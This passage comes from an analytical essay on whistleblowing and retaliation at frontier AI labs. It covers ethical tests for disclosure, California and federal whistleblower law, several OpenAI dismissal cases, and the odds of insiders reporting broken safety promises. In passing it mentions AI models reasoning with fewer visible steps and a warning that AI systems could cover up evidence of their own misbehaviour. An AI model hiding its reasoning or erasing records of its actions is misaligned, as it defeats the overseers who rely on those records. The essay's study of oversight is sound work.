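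These elements help explain why the public cases differ so much. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* barely dissented from anyone, and they could hardly have been disloyal when chief executives signed too. Coxon dissented and made accusations, but against whole companies. If the engineer revealed who had ordered her test stopped, she would be dissenting, being disloyal and accusing a particular person.

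Bok also thought that only a present or imminent danger justifies an alarm, not a risk far in the future. By that standard, a warning about the end of the decade is a policy argument, which people should be free to make but which doesn't justify breaking a confidence. The release in ten days is imminent, even though the harm from it is uncertain. Bok's condition works well here if it applies to the decision that creates the danger. If it applied to the harm itself, an employee might have to wait until a dangerous model was already on sale.

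In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected that De George's approach makes the duty depend on preventing harm, which whistleblowers rarely manage to do. Davis based the duty on complicity. On his account, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she is a voluntary member of an organisation that is legitimate overall, and she justifiably and correctly believes both that it is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks.

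This theory works better under uncertainty, because exposing people to a danger without their consent can be wrong even if no harm results. It also applies when no law has been broken, and it comes closest to how Coxon described his motives: "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race." Resigning would not have ended his involvement entirely, since the lab kept the models he had helped to train. The engineer contributes too, because her lab cites the results from her systems as a reason to trust the model.

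But Davis's account depends on whether the lab is doing serious wrong, which people in the industry disagree about. Hubinger accepted that the danger was real but kept working at Anthropic. Davis's conditions also don't cover how much to reveal or whether to try other routes first. They may persuade someone that she can't stay silent, but she would need De George's and Bok's conditions to decide what to say.

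### The argument for going public as a last resort

Taking the most useful parts of these accounts together, the case for revealing a confidential fact might run as follows.

1. The lab's conduct exposes people outside it to a serious risk that they have not agreed to bear.
2. The employee knows a fact about that risk which outsiders need and can't get in another way.
3. Those with the power to reduce the risk have had a fair chance to do so and have not, or they can't act in time.
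4. Publishing the fact would probably do more good than harm.
5. The public's interest in the fact outweighs her promise to keep it secret.

If all five are true, she may publish the fact, along with as little else as possible. Each premise is open to dispute.

The risk may exist only in the employee's mind. Suppose that four people can read the job logs, that there is no real problem in them, and that each reader has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that there is one and going to the press. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

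1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

With forty readers it would be more than 98 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each act alone, the one with the most extreme judgement tends to decide for everyone.

In practice colleagues discuss what they see, and most people who misread a log will find out when they ask about it. The remedy is to consult someone before publishing, such as a colleague or an outside expert arranged through AIWI. Labs face the same problem. If several labs decide separately whether a model is safe enough to build, the most optimistic one sets the risk for everybody. A lab that tells its staff not to act on their own judgement should therefore be able to explain why it may do so itself.

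The second premise rules out many disclosures, because nobody needs to reveal a secret just to say that superintelligence is dangerous. But outsiders sometimes need secret information to judge conduct that is legal. Wiblin describes how Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that would have let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington. After the text leaked and people criticized it, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft. Wiblin doesn't say who leaked it, and it may not have been an employee.

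The third premise is the most open to self-deception, because the person who wants to speak decides whether the other routes have failed. An employee who believes humanity is in danger may regard any answer except "we'll stop" as a failure. The fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not define "failed".

Some signs of failure don't depend much on her opinion. The lab may miss a deadline she set in writing or reply without addressing the fact she raised, or the only officials with authority may be unable to act before the release. The original six-day case could show all three signs. In the lawful version, the board may have read the results carefully and accepted a risk that she would not. I don't think losing that argument is enough to entitle her to publish confidential results. Her claim would be much stronger if independent experts who had seen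 the results privately also thought the decision reckless.

Whether a leak helps rivals and thieves, as the usual objection to the fourth premise claims, depends almost entirely on its contents. "Six days out of twenty" is useless to a competitor, but the attack scenarios in the engineer's logs could be valuable to a criminal. She should therefore not give the complete logs to a reporter, who may store them badly or publish more than she expected. An employee who knows of an unrepaired security hole has an even stronger reason to avoid the press, because thieves would learn where to look before the lab could fix it.

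False alarms could do harm more slowly, by using up the public's attention. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers joked about losing count of the open letters they had signed, and sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is meant to make AI products seem powerful. Yet Coxon still reached an enormous audience after two years of letters and testimony. The Hugging Face attack had made his warning easier to believe, so the public may be judging warnings partly by events. A specific claim that proves false would probably do more damage than another gloomy opinion. If a newspaper reported the six-day test and the lab then showed that another team had finished it, editors would be warier of the next engineer who brought them a real problem.

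Her promise of confidentiality also matters. Labs can't function if every meeting might appear in a newspaper, and colleagues who spoke freely in front of her relied on her discretion. But she probably didn't agree to help the company mislead people about safety when she agreed to protect its secrets. Her promise therefore carries much less weight in the six-day case, where the lab has published something untrue, than in the lawful version, where it has only been vague.

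Before revealing anything, the engineer could also ask publicly, under her own name, how many days the cyberattack test ran. The lab reported completing the evaluation but didn't state how long it took. Her question would rely only on public information, and it would show reporters what to investigate. If the lab replied that the test had run for twenty days, she would have a specific false statement to take to the Attorney General. However, her managers would immediately guess why she was asking.

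## Retaliation, and how it can be proved

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to someone because of a disclosure. Suppose the engineer writes to a director that the cyberattack test stopped on day six, and her lab dismisses her six weeks later. The dispute would be over whether the lab dismissed her because of what she wrote, and nearly all the evidence on that point would be in the lab's own files.

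### Why the reason for a dismissal is hard to establish

The lab chooses who investigates the engineer, what they write down and which reason it gives her. She loses her work email and chat messages on the day she leaves. A court can order the lab to hand over documents, but only after she sues and persuades a judge that the case is worth hearing. If her contract sends disputes to private arbitration, she will usually see fewer documents, and the public may see none. The pending federal bill would stop companies from relying on arbitration clauses that staff signed before the dispute began.

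An employer with a good reason for a dismissal may also keep quiet about it. Explaining the dismissal in public could expose colleagues who gave evidence, invite a defamation claim or reveal the secret the company was trying to protect. thezvi, who is generally sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that the company might have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain itself.

The hardest cases are those where the employee broke a rule. Suppose the engineer had copied the job logs to her home computer, which her lab forbids. Her manager, angry about what she wrote, asks the security team to check her computer use, and they find the copy. Nobody would have looked for it if she had kept quiet.

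The best evidence of retaliation is often how the lab treats other people who break the same rule. Suppose the security team finds that eight employees took files home. Three of them had criticised the lab's testing, and the lab dismisses only those three. There are 56 ways to choose three people out of eight, so a lab choosing three at random would pick those three about 2 percent of the time. The lab might still answer that the files those three took were more sensitive, and a court would have to look at the files to decide.

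### What each side has to prove

An employee first has to show that the law protects her disclosure, and many warnings about AI don't qualify. Section 1102.5, SB 53's whistleblower clause and the federal bill all then apply the "contributing factor" test. The engineer would have to show it was more likely than not that her message to the director contributed to her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. British law is stricter, because a dismissed worker wins this kind of claim only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for the dismissal.

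Some courts had required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, but in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that an employee can succeed under section 1102.5 even if the stated reason is true, as long as retaliation also played a part. The copied job logs would therefore not defeat the engineer's claim at this stage.

The lab would then have to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a higher standard than "more likely than not". Courts don't put a number on it, but suppose it means about 75 percent. If a judge thought there was a 65 percent chance that the lab would have dismissed anyone who took those logs home, the lab would lose, but it would win under the ordinary standard. If the lab did meet the higher standard, the engineer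 would lose even though her message had contributed to her dismissal.

Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer produces evidence to the contrary. The engineer's six weeks fall well inside that period. The federal bill has no such presumption, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one. The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further and sets no time limit. Once a person shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

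The 90-day rule works best for someone who has made a single report. A safety researcher whose job is to raise concerns will have raised one within 90 days of almost any date, so outsiders can infer very little from the timing of her dismissal. An employer could also avoid the rule by waiting until day 91 to retaliate.

An employee who can't wait for a trial may get help sooner. California's Labor Commissioner can ask a court for a temporary order after finding "reasonable cause" to believe that an employer is breaking the law, a standard that is easier to meet than showing a contributing factor. Gitau and colleagues would like the federal bill to allow the same.

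### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He says he sent board members a memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was too weak, and that human resources reprimanded him for it and later told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal.

OpenAI's main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. According to thezvi, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI told the New York Times that July that it appreciated his concerns but that they had not led to his departure.

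If a court believed his account of what human resources said, he would easily pass the contributing-factor test, because the statement would amount to an admission, which employers rarely make. OpenAI would then need to show that it dismissed people for sharing redacted documents even when they had never written to the board. The six-month gap counts against the company, though it may have discovered the document late.

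But he would probably have lost at the first step, since poor security at an AI company was not in itself illegal and section 1102.5 protects only reports of suspected violations. The 90-day presumption wouldn't have helped him either, because he approached the board in 2023 and lost his job the following April. Under the federal bill, his memo would very likely count as a report of an "AI security vulnerability".

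### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress' press release about the report, she had warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues note that she denies the discrimination.

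Her case differs from Aschenbrenner's because she was accused of discrimination, which had nothing to do with safety or secrets. An employer can't ignore a credible discrimination complaint, so a court could accept this reason for her dismissal if the evidence supported it. But OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. If she told managers that the safeguards broke child-protection law, the 90-day presumption would probably apply. A general warning that the product was unwise would be harder to protect.

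A few dates would help greatly to settle this case. If the male employee complained before she opposed the launch, it would be hard to argue that someone invented the complaint to get rid of her. If he complained afterwards, or if an executive who wanted the launch asked him to complain, OpenAI would have much more to explain. A court would also want to know how the company had treated other senior people accused of the same thing. Sayidali and colleagues are right that almost nobody can prove retaliation from the outside, but these are ordinary questions that a lawsuit could answer.

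### Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper, led by Balesni and Korbak, on the value of reading a model's "chain of thought", the working notes it writes before answering. Investigators use these notes to find out why a model misbehaved. Much of what is known about the dismissals comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

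In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

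Greenblatt was also connected to OpenAI through METR, which hired him as a contractor to help read the logs in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had allowed the investigation and put Korbak on the team working with METR. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR was getting too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

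On 1 September The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. California law generally bars employers from demanding access to staff's personal messages, except in misconduct investigations. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.

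A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

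### What each side says

All three say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as implying that he had leaked. Korbak wrote on X that it had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, as the Associated Press reported. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

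On 8 October, the researchers posted on X a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

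OpenAI first accused the three researchers of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after what it called a thorough investigation, it said that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI told National Public Radio, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also released a memo in which a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

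Later statements made the reasons less clear. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang merely having access to the inbox. The company hasn't said whether it objected to how Wang used that access or to something else. Courts often treat a change in an employer's explanation as a sign of pretext, but OpenAI's explanations are vague enough to be consistent with each other.

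### Steps in Congress and the courts

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said on the day of the first report that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats sent Sam Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

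The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. From January, Democratic committee chairs could issue a subpoena for the same answers.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. If those two employees kept their jobs and their standing, OpenAI would have some evidence for its claim that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

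California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law and focuses on the Hugging Face attack, which the Attorney General blames on the company's internal culture. It isn't an employment case, but it could bring internal warnings to light. The three researchers do not appear to have sued by early December. That is little indication of how strong their position is, because California generally allows three years to bring a claim under section 1102.5.

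### Applying the tests to the three dismissals

The researchers' biggest legal difficulty would probably be showing that they had made a protected disclosure. Neither METR nor Redwood Research is a government agency, so section 1102.5 and SB 53 don't protect conversations with them. Concerns that staff raise with a superior can qualify, and Balesni and Korbak both raised some. But Balesni mostly argued against a kind of design that companies might adopt, and Korbak argued about METR's access. To rely on section 1102.5, they must have reasonably suspected a breach of law, such as a violation of OpenAI's published framework. As safety staff, they could also rely on SB 53 if they had reported a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Their private emails and messages might contain such a report, but the public accounts don't describe one.

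If a court did find a protected disclosure, the 90-day presumption would be easy to trigger. The 90 days before 1 October began on 3 July, and the August proposal and the METR investigation both came after that. But these three had been raising concerns all summer, so any dismissal in September or October would have met the condition. OpenAI could also point to the story in The Information as an innocent explanation for the timing, because companies commonly investigate after a leak.

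The researchers' best evidence on the contributing-factor test is what they say OpenAI told them. By their account, its explanations to Balesni and Korbak were about their contact with outside safety groups. If the law protected that contact, OpenAI would have come close to admitting that it contributed to the dismissals. Because the law doesn't, the researchers would have to connect the dismissals to what they had said inside the company. They would need to show that the people who made the decision knew about their arguments and cared about them.

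OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. It could say that Balesni and Korbak used an unapproved app, with messages set to vanish, to talk to a man it suspected of leaking its secrets. That would worry any company. But OpenAI would need examples of other staff dismissed for doing the same, and Korbak says that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If dozens of OpenAI staff used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, the defence would be weak. In Wang's case, OpenAI would first have to name the policy she broke.

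The three dismissals are also separate cases. A court might find that OpenAI had good grounds for one and not the others, even though all three happened at the same hour.

### The evidence that would decide it

Most of the documents that could settle the dispute are in OpenAI's hands.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The file on the leak inquiry | OpenAI | Whom investigators questioned, how they chose them, and how they treated people who weren't critics |
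| Rules on Signal and outside contacts, as they stood in September | OpenAI, and probably staff | Whether the "clear policies" were clear |
| The proposal Balesni sent to Greenblatt, and his authorisation | OpenAI, Balesni, Greenblatt | Whether the proposal contained design secrets |
| Korbak's Slack messages to Greenblatt | OpenAI | Whether he went beyond his role with METR |
| Wang's request to lose access, email logs and report of the mistake | OpenAI | Whether her account is accurate |
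| Earlier warnings to any of the three | OpenAI and the researcher concerned | Whether "more than once" is true |
| Messages among those who decided | OpenAI | Whether the researchers' advocacy came up |

The deleted Signal messages are probably beyond recovery, so neither side can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything. The proposal that Balesni sent is the most useful evidence, because an independent expert could compare it with OpenAI's secrets and report whether it revealed any, without publishing any of the proposal.

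I don't think anyone can tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI dismissed the three for their safety work. OpenAI may be sincere in saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns" and still have dismissed at least one researcher mainly for how he talked to an evaluator it had invited in. That might not be retaliation under any statute, but it would be a serious problem for a company whose safety commitments depend on such evaluators.

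### The effect on remaining staff

Even a fair dismissal can silence colleagues, because they respond to what they think happened. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote on X that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who helped announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, argued that embedded evaluators can work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators (quoted by thezvi).

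All of this comes from the dismissed researchers or from critics of the company. Nobody has measured the effect, but it is plausible. An employee who reads that colleagues lost their jobs after messaging an evaluator may send fewer messages. She won't know whether her own conduct is safe, because OpenAI hasn't explained what her colleagues did.

All the current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, two months after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, did so anonymously. His dismissal may have made them more fearful, but the exit agreements may have too.

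OpenAI could reduce the damage by explaining more, but its experience with Aschenbrenner may discourage it. As thezvi points out, the company told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and this made the company look worse because outsiders could judge how trivial the leaked line seemed. A vague reason avoids this scrutiny, so a company's lawyers will usually prefer one, even though it alarms staff more.

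### What the 2024 letter's principles would have required

Most of the letter's principles would not have prevented these dismissals. The first protects critics' vested equity but not their jobs, and nothing public suggests OpenAI has interfered with that equity. The fourth covers the public release of confidential information, and all three say they released none. That principle could matter to whoever did speak to The Information, if that person had tried other routes first.

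The second principle is an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. A route that nobody can trace back to the employee would have to work rather like a Signal chat with disappearing messages, and in this case OpenAI's investigators apparently treated the missing messages as grounds for suspicion. A lab that adopted this principle would have to accept that some conversations with outside experts leave no record, and would therefore have to name an approved channel for them in advance.

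Only the third principle, which lets staff raise concerns with outsiders if they protect trade secrets, bears directly on the dispute. Balesni's proposal would qualify if he removed the secrets, as he says he did. The principle would not cover any of the three if they had passed on how Astra works, since a model's design is clearly a trade secret. It doesn't apply to Wang's email, because nobody has suggested that she was raising a concern by opening it.

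The signatories also didn't say who should decide whether a company had kept its promise not to retaliate.

### Would clear rules on talking to evaluators have helped?

In their letter the researchers urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic, for example, gave METR staff access similar to an employee's in October and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. OpenAI announced a wider programme for outside evaluators in November, and Inc. Russia reports that the company kept the right to withhold some material.

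A rule like Anthropic's would have told Korbak what he could discuss. It would not have ended the dispute on its own, because OpenAI suspected a leak about model design, which Anthropic's rule also forbids, and the researchers deny that they leaked anything. The rule would need to cover the channel as well as the content:

> You may discuss test results, incident logs and safety concerns with staff and contractors of an approved evaluator. Do not discuss model architecture. Use the shared workspace, which keeps a copy for both organisations. If you use another channel by mistake, copy the messages into the workspace within two days.

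With this rule, both sides could have checked what Korbak wrote. Greenblatt's two roles would still have caused trouble. He was a contractor for METR on the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak could have written to him about those. But Balesni was talking to him about an unrelated industry proposal and would have needed separate written permission. The rule would not have helped Wang.

The rule also has a drawback. An engineer who suspects that managers are limiting what an evaluator sees may not want to say so in a workspace those managers can read. A lab should therefore exempt reports that the evaluator is being obstructed and let staff make them through the evaluator's own confidential contact. If OpenAI had told its staff they could do this, Korbak could have taken his complaint about METR's access straight to METR.

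Rules about evaluators also don't protect an employee like the executive who opposed adult mode. To protect people like her and the engineer, a lab could promise written reasons whenever it dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern in the past year, and let a director who had no part in the decision review the file before the dismissal takes effect. The director could ask how the lab had treated others who broke the same rule. The lab could keep its secrets, since the reasons would go only to the employee and the director, and it would be better able to defend the dismissal if the employee later sued.

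## Whether insider warnings make a lab's other safety promises checkable

Advocates want a right to warn for the public's sake as well as the employee's. Outsiders can't check most of a lab's promises, but its staff can check some of them, and a lab that expects its staff to report a broken promise has a reason to keep it. If that is right, outsiders can also take some comfort when nobody reports anything. The argument has five premises:

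1. The promise is precise enough for the lab to break it clearly.
2. Some employees would see the breach.
3. At least one of them would report it.
4. Whoever received the report would believe it and could confirm it.
5. A confirmed breach would cost the lab something.

All five conditions have to hold, because if any one fails, the engineer's lab could cut its cyberattack test from twenty days to six without facing consequences.

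### Promises precise enough to break

A promise of twenty working days is easy to check because anyone with the job logs can count the days. Few real promises are as easy to check. Many safety frameworks state that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", which leaves employees no breach to report.

Thresholds can be vague too. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model into its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the benchmarks it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response. Labs revise these documents often, so both examples may be out of date.

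Other promises depend on judgement. Two honest engineers could read the same results and disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards had reduced a risk "sufficiently" for release, as its framework requires. If one of them went to the board, she would be reporting a disagreement, and the board could reasonably side with her colleague. Insider warnings are therefore much more useful for checking promises about procedure, such as how long a test runs or who has to approve a launch, than for checking promises that a model is safe.

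### Employees who would see the breach

Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the technical teams working with a model will be the first to know when it develops a dangerous ability. The number of witnesses to a broken promise varies widely. William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls, so a false claim about security would have had many potential witnesses. Only four people read the engineer's job logs. If a few executives privately agreed to ignore a committee's advice, they might be the only witnesses.

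Employees often see only part of a breach. A team that is supposed to get a fixed share of the company's chips knows how many it received, but probably not how many the company has.

### The chance that someone reports it

Suppose that n employees know about a breach, and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability q of reporting it. The chance that a given employee stays silent is 1 − q, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

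1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5 percent and twenty people know, the result is 64 percent. If only three people know, it is 14 percent.

The 5 percent figure is made up, and nobody has measured the real one, but the example shows that a group can be fairly likely to produce a report even if almost all its members would keep quiet.

These numbers also determine how much outsiders can learn from silence. Imagine 1,000 promises, of which labs have broken 200, so that before hearing anything an outsider would put the chance of a breach at 20 percent. If each breach has twenty witnesses, insiders report about 128 and about 72 stay hidden. The 800 kept promises also produce no reports. An outsider looking at a promise that nobody has complained about is therefore looking at one of 872, of which 72 are broken:

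72 ÷ 872 ≈ 8 percent

With three witnesses per breach, only about 29 breaches come to light and 171 stay hidden, so the chance of a breach when no one has spoken up is 171 ÷ 971, or about 18 percent. Silence from twenty witnesses cuts the chance of a breach by more than half, but silence from three hardly changes it.

A report is stronger evidence than silence, but it isn't proof. Suppose that insiders also raise false alarms about 40 of the 800 kept promises, or 5 percent. If each breach has twenty witnesses, 128 of the 168 reports would be true, or 76 percent. If each has three, only 29 of 69 would be true, or about 42 percent. It therefore makes sense to investigate a report from a small team before publicizing it.

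These figures assume that nobody has reported a breach to anyone, but the public usually knows only that it hasn't heard of one. The engineer might have told the board or California's Attorney General in confidence. If half of reported breaches never became public, an outsider should still put the chance of a breach at about 15 percent rather than 8 when there are twenty potential witnesses. The Attorney General's annual totals will help a little from 2027, but they won't show which lab or promise a report was about.

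### Why the real chance is probably lower

The calculation treats each employee's choice as independent, but colleagues share managers, lawyers and news. Suppose that in a relaxed year each of the twenty witnesses has a 10 percent chance of reporting, and that in a frightened year, perhaps after a colleague's dismissal, nobody reports anything. If the two kinds of year are equally common, each witness's average chance of reporting is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 64 to 44 percent. Adding witnesses can never raise it above 50 percent, because nobody reports in a frightened year. An outsider who hears no report and can't tell which kind of year it was should lower a 20 percent suspicion of a broken promise only to about 12 percent. Silence may be even less reassuring than this, since a lab in a hurry may be both more likely to break a promise and more likely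 to frighten its staff.

People in a large group may also assume that someone else will speak up. A hundred witnesses who each have a 1 percent chance of reporting are no more likely to produce a report than twenty who each have a 5 percent chance.

Labs can reduce the number of witnesses without meaning to hide anything. Dividing a project into compartments makes theft harder, but if it cuts the number of people who know about a shortened test from twenty to three, the chance of a report drops from 64 to 14 percent. A lab could avoid much of this drop by restricting who sees a model's design while letting many staff see the schedule and status of every safety test.

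AI is likely to reduce the number further. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If an AI agent scheduled the cyberattack test, ran it and wrote it up, perhaps only one person would open the logs, and the chance of a report would be 5 percent. The logs might also be unreliable. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools that record their activity as critical to security. A lab could instruct its agents to flag any departure from the framework, but the lab would also decide who read the flags.

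However, a lab that habitually breaks its promises gives its staff many chances to report it. If three people witness a shortened test at each of five releases, and each decides independently every time whether to report it, the chance of at least one report rises from 14 percent after one release to 54 percent after five. In practice, someone who kept quiet about the first shortened test will often keep quiet about the fifth, so the real increase would be smaller.

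### Four cases, and what the companies replied

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites press reports that leading AI companies had fallen short of commitments to invest in safety and had rushed releases. Most of those reports relied on insiders, so they are a rough test of whether insider warnings make a lab's safety promises checkable.

The best-known case is about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to its Superalignment team. Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman agreed that the company had a lot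 more to do. In August 2024 he described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

This is a different promise, because it covers safety work that OpenAI would have done anyway. The original promise was also vaguer than it looked. "Secured" could mean chips already running or chips on order, and a team short of chips in its first year might in theory have caught up by its fourth. The team's members saw the shortage and several people reported it, so two of the premises held. But without a clear definition, nobody outside OpenAI could prove that it had broken the promise, and no law penalised doing so.

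The case of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is closer to the engineer's. OpenAI and other companies had voluntarily committed to the White House that they would test models before release. That July, The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing was tight.

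Here both sides agreed on the most important fact, which is rare. The disclosure still couldn't show that OpenAI had broken its commitment, because the commitment didn't specify how long testing should last. If OpenAI had promised twenty working days, its reply would have confirmed that it broke the promise.

Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft involved a more precise rule. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model. After the story appeared, it acknowledged that it had run a small test with an early version of the model without the board's prior approval.

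Kokotajlo was right about the main fact. He gave his name, so readers could judge his position, and reporters could press Microsoft on a specific claim. But outsiders learned of the trial more than a year after it happened, too late to affect it. They could hardly have noticed the breach themselves, because few knew in 2022 that the board existed.

In the most recent case, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If that report is accurate, they raised the problem only inside the company. The public heard about the warnings after the attack. A warning that reaches only the managers responsible for a problem doesn't give outsiders a check on the company.

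These cases can't show how often insiders report breaches, because they don't include unreported ones. They do suggest that labs' critics worry too much about finding witnesses and too little about vague promises. In the first two cases people spoke up, but the wording of the promise let the company avoid being held to it.

### What a confirmed breach costs

None of the first three disclosures seems to have led to a fine, because the commitments were voluntary or private. SB 53 has changed this for large developers in California, though not by much. Suppose there is a 64 percent chance that somebody reports the engineer's shortened test and a 50 percent chance that the state then confirms a violation. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is:

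0.64 × 0.5 × $1 million = $320,000

If launching two weeks early is worth $20 million to the lab, no sensible executive would change the schedule to avoid a fine of that size. The 50 percent may also be too high, since regulators have few people who can read such logs.

Other consequences can be more serious than the fine. A lab about to sell shares can't easily risk a false statement about its testing, and researchers may leave a company that lied about its safety work. Courts can also order changes. California's suit against OpenAI covers more than the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called that attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit is a much more serious threat than a $1 million penalty, but the state brought it after a very public failure. A quiet breach that harmed nobody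 would probably lead to little more than the fine and some embarrassment.

### Interviews and whistleblowers in plans for AI treaties

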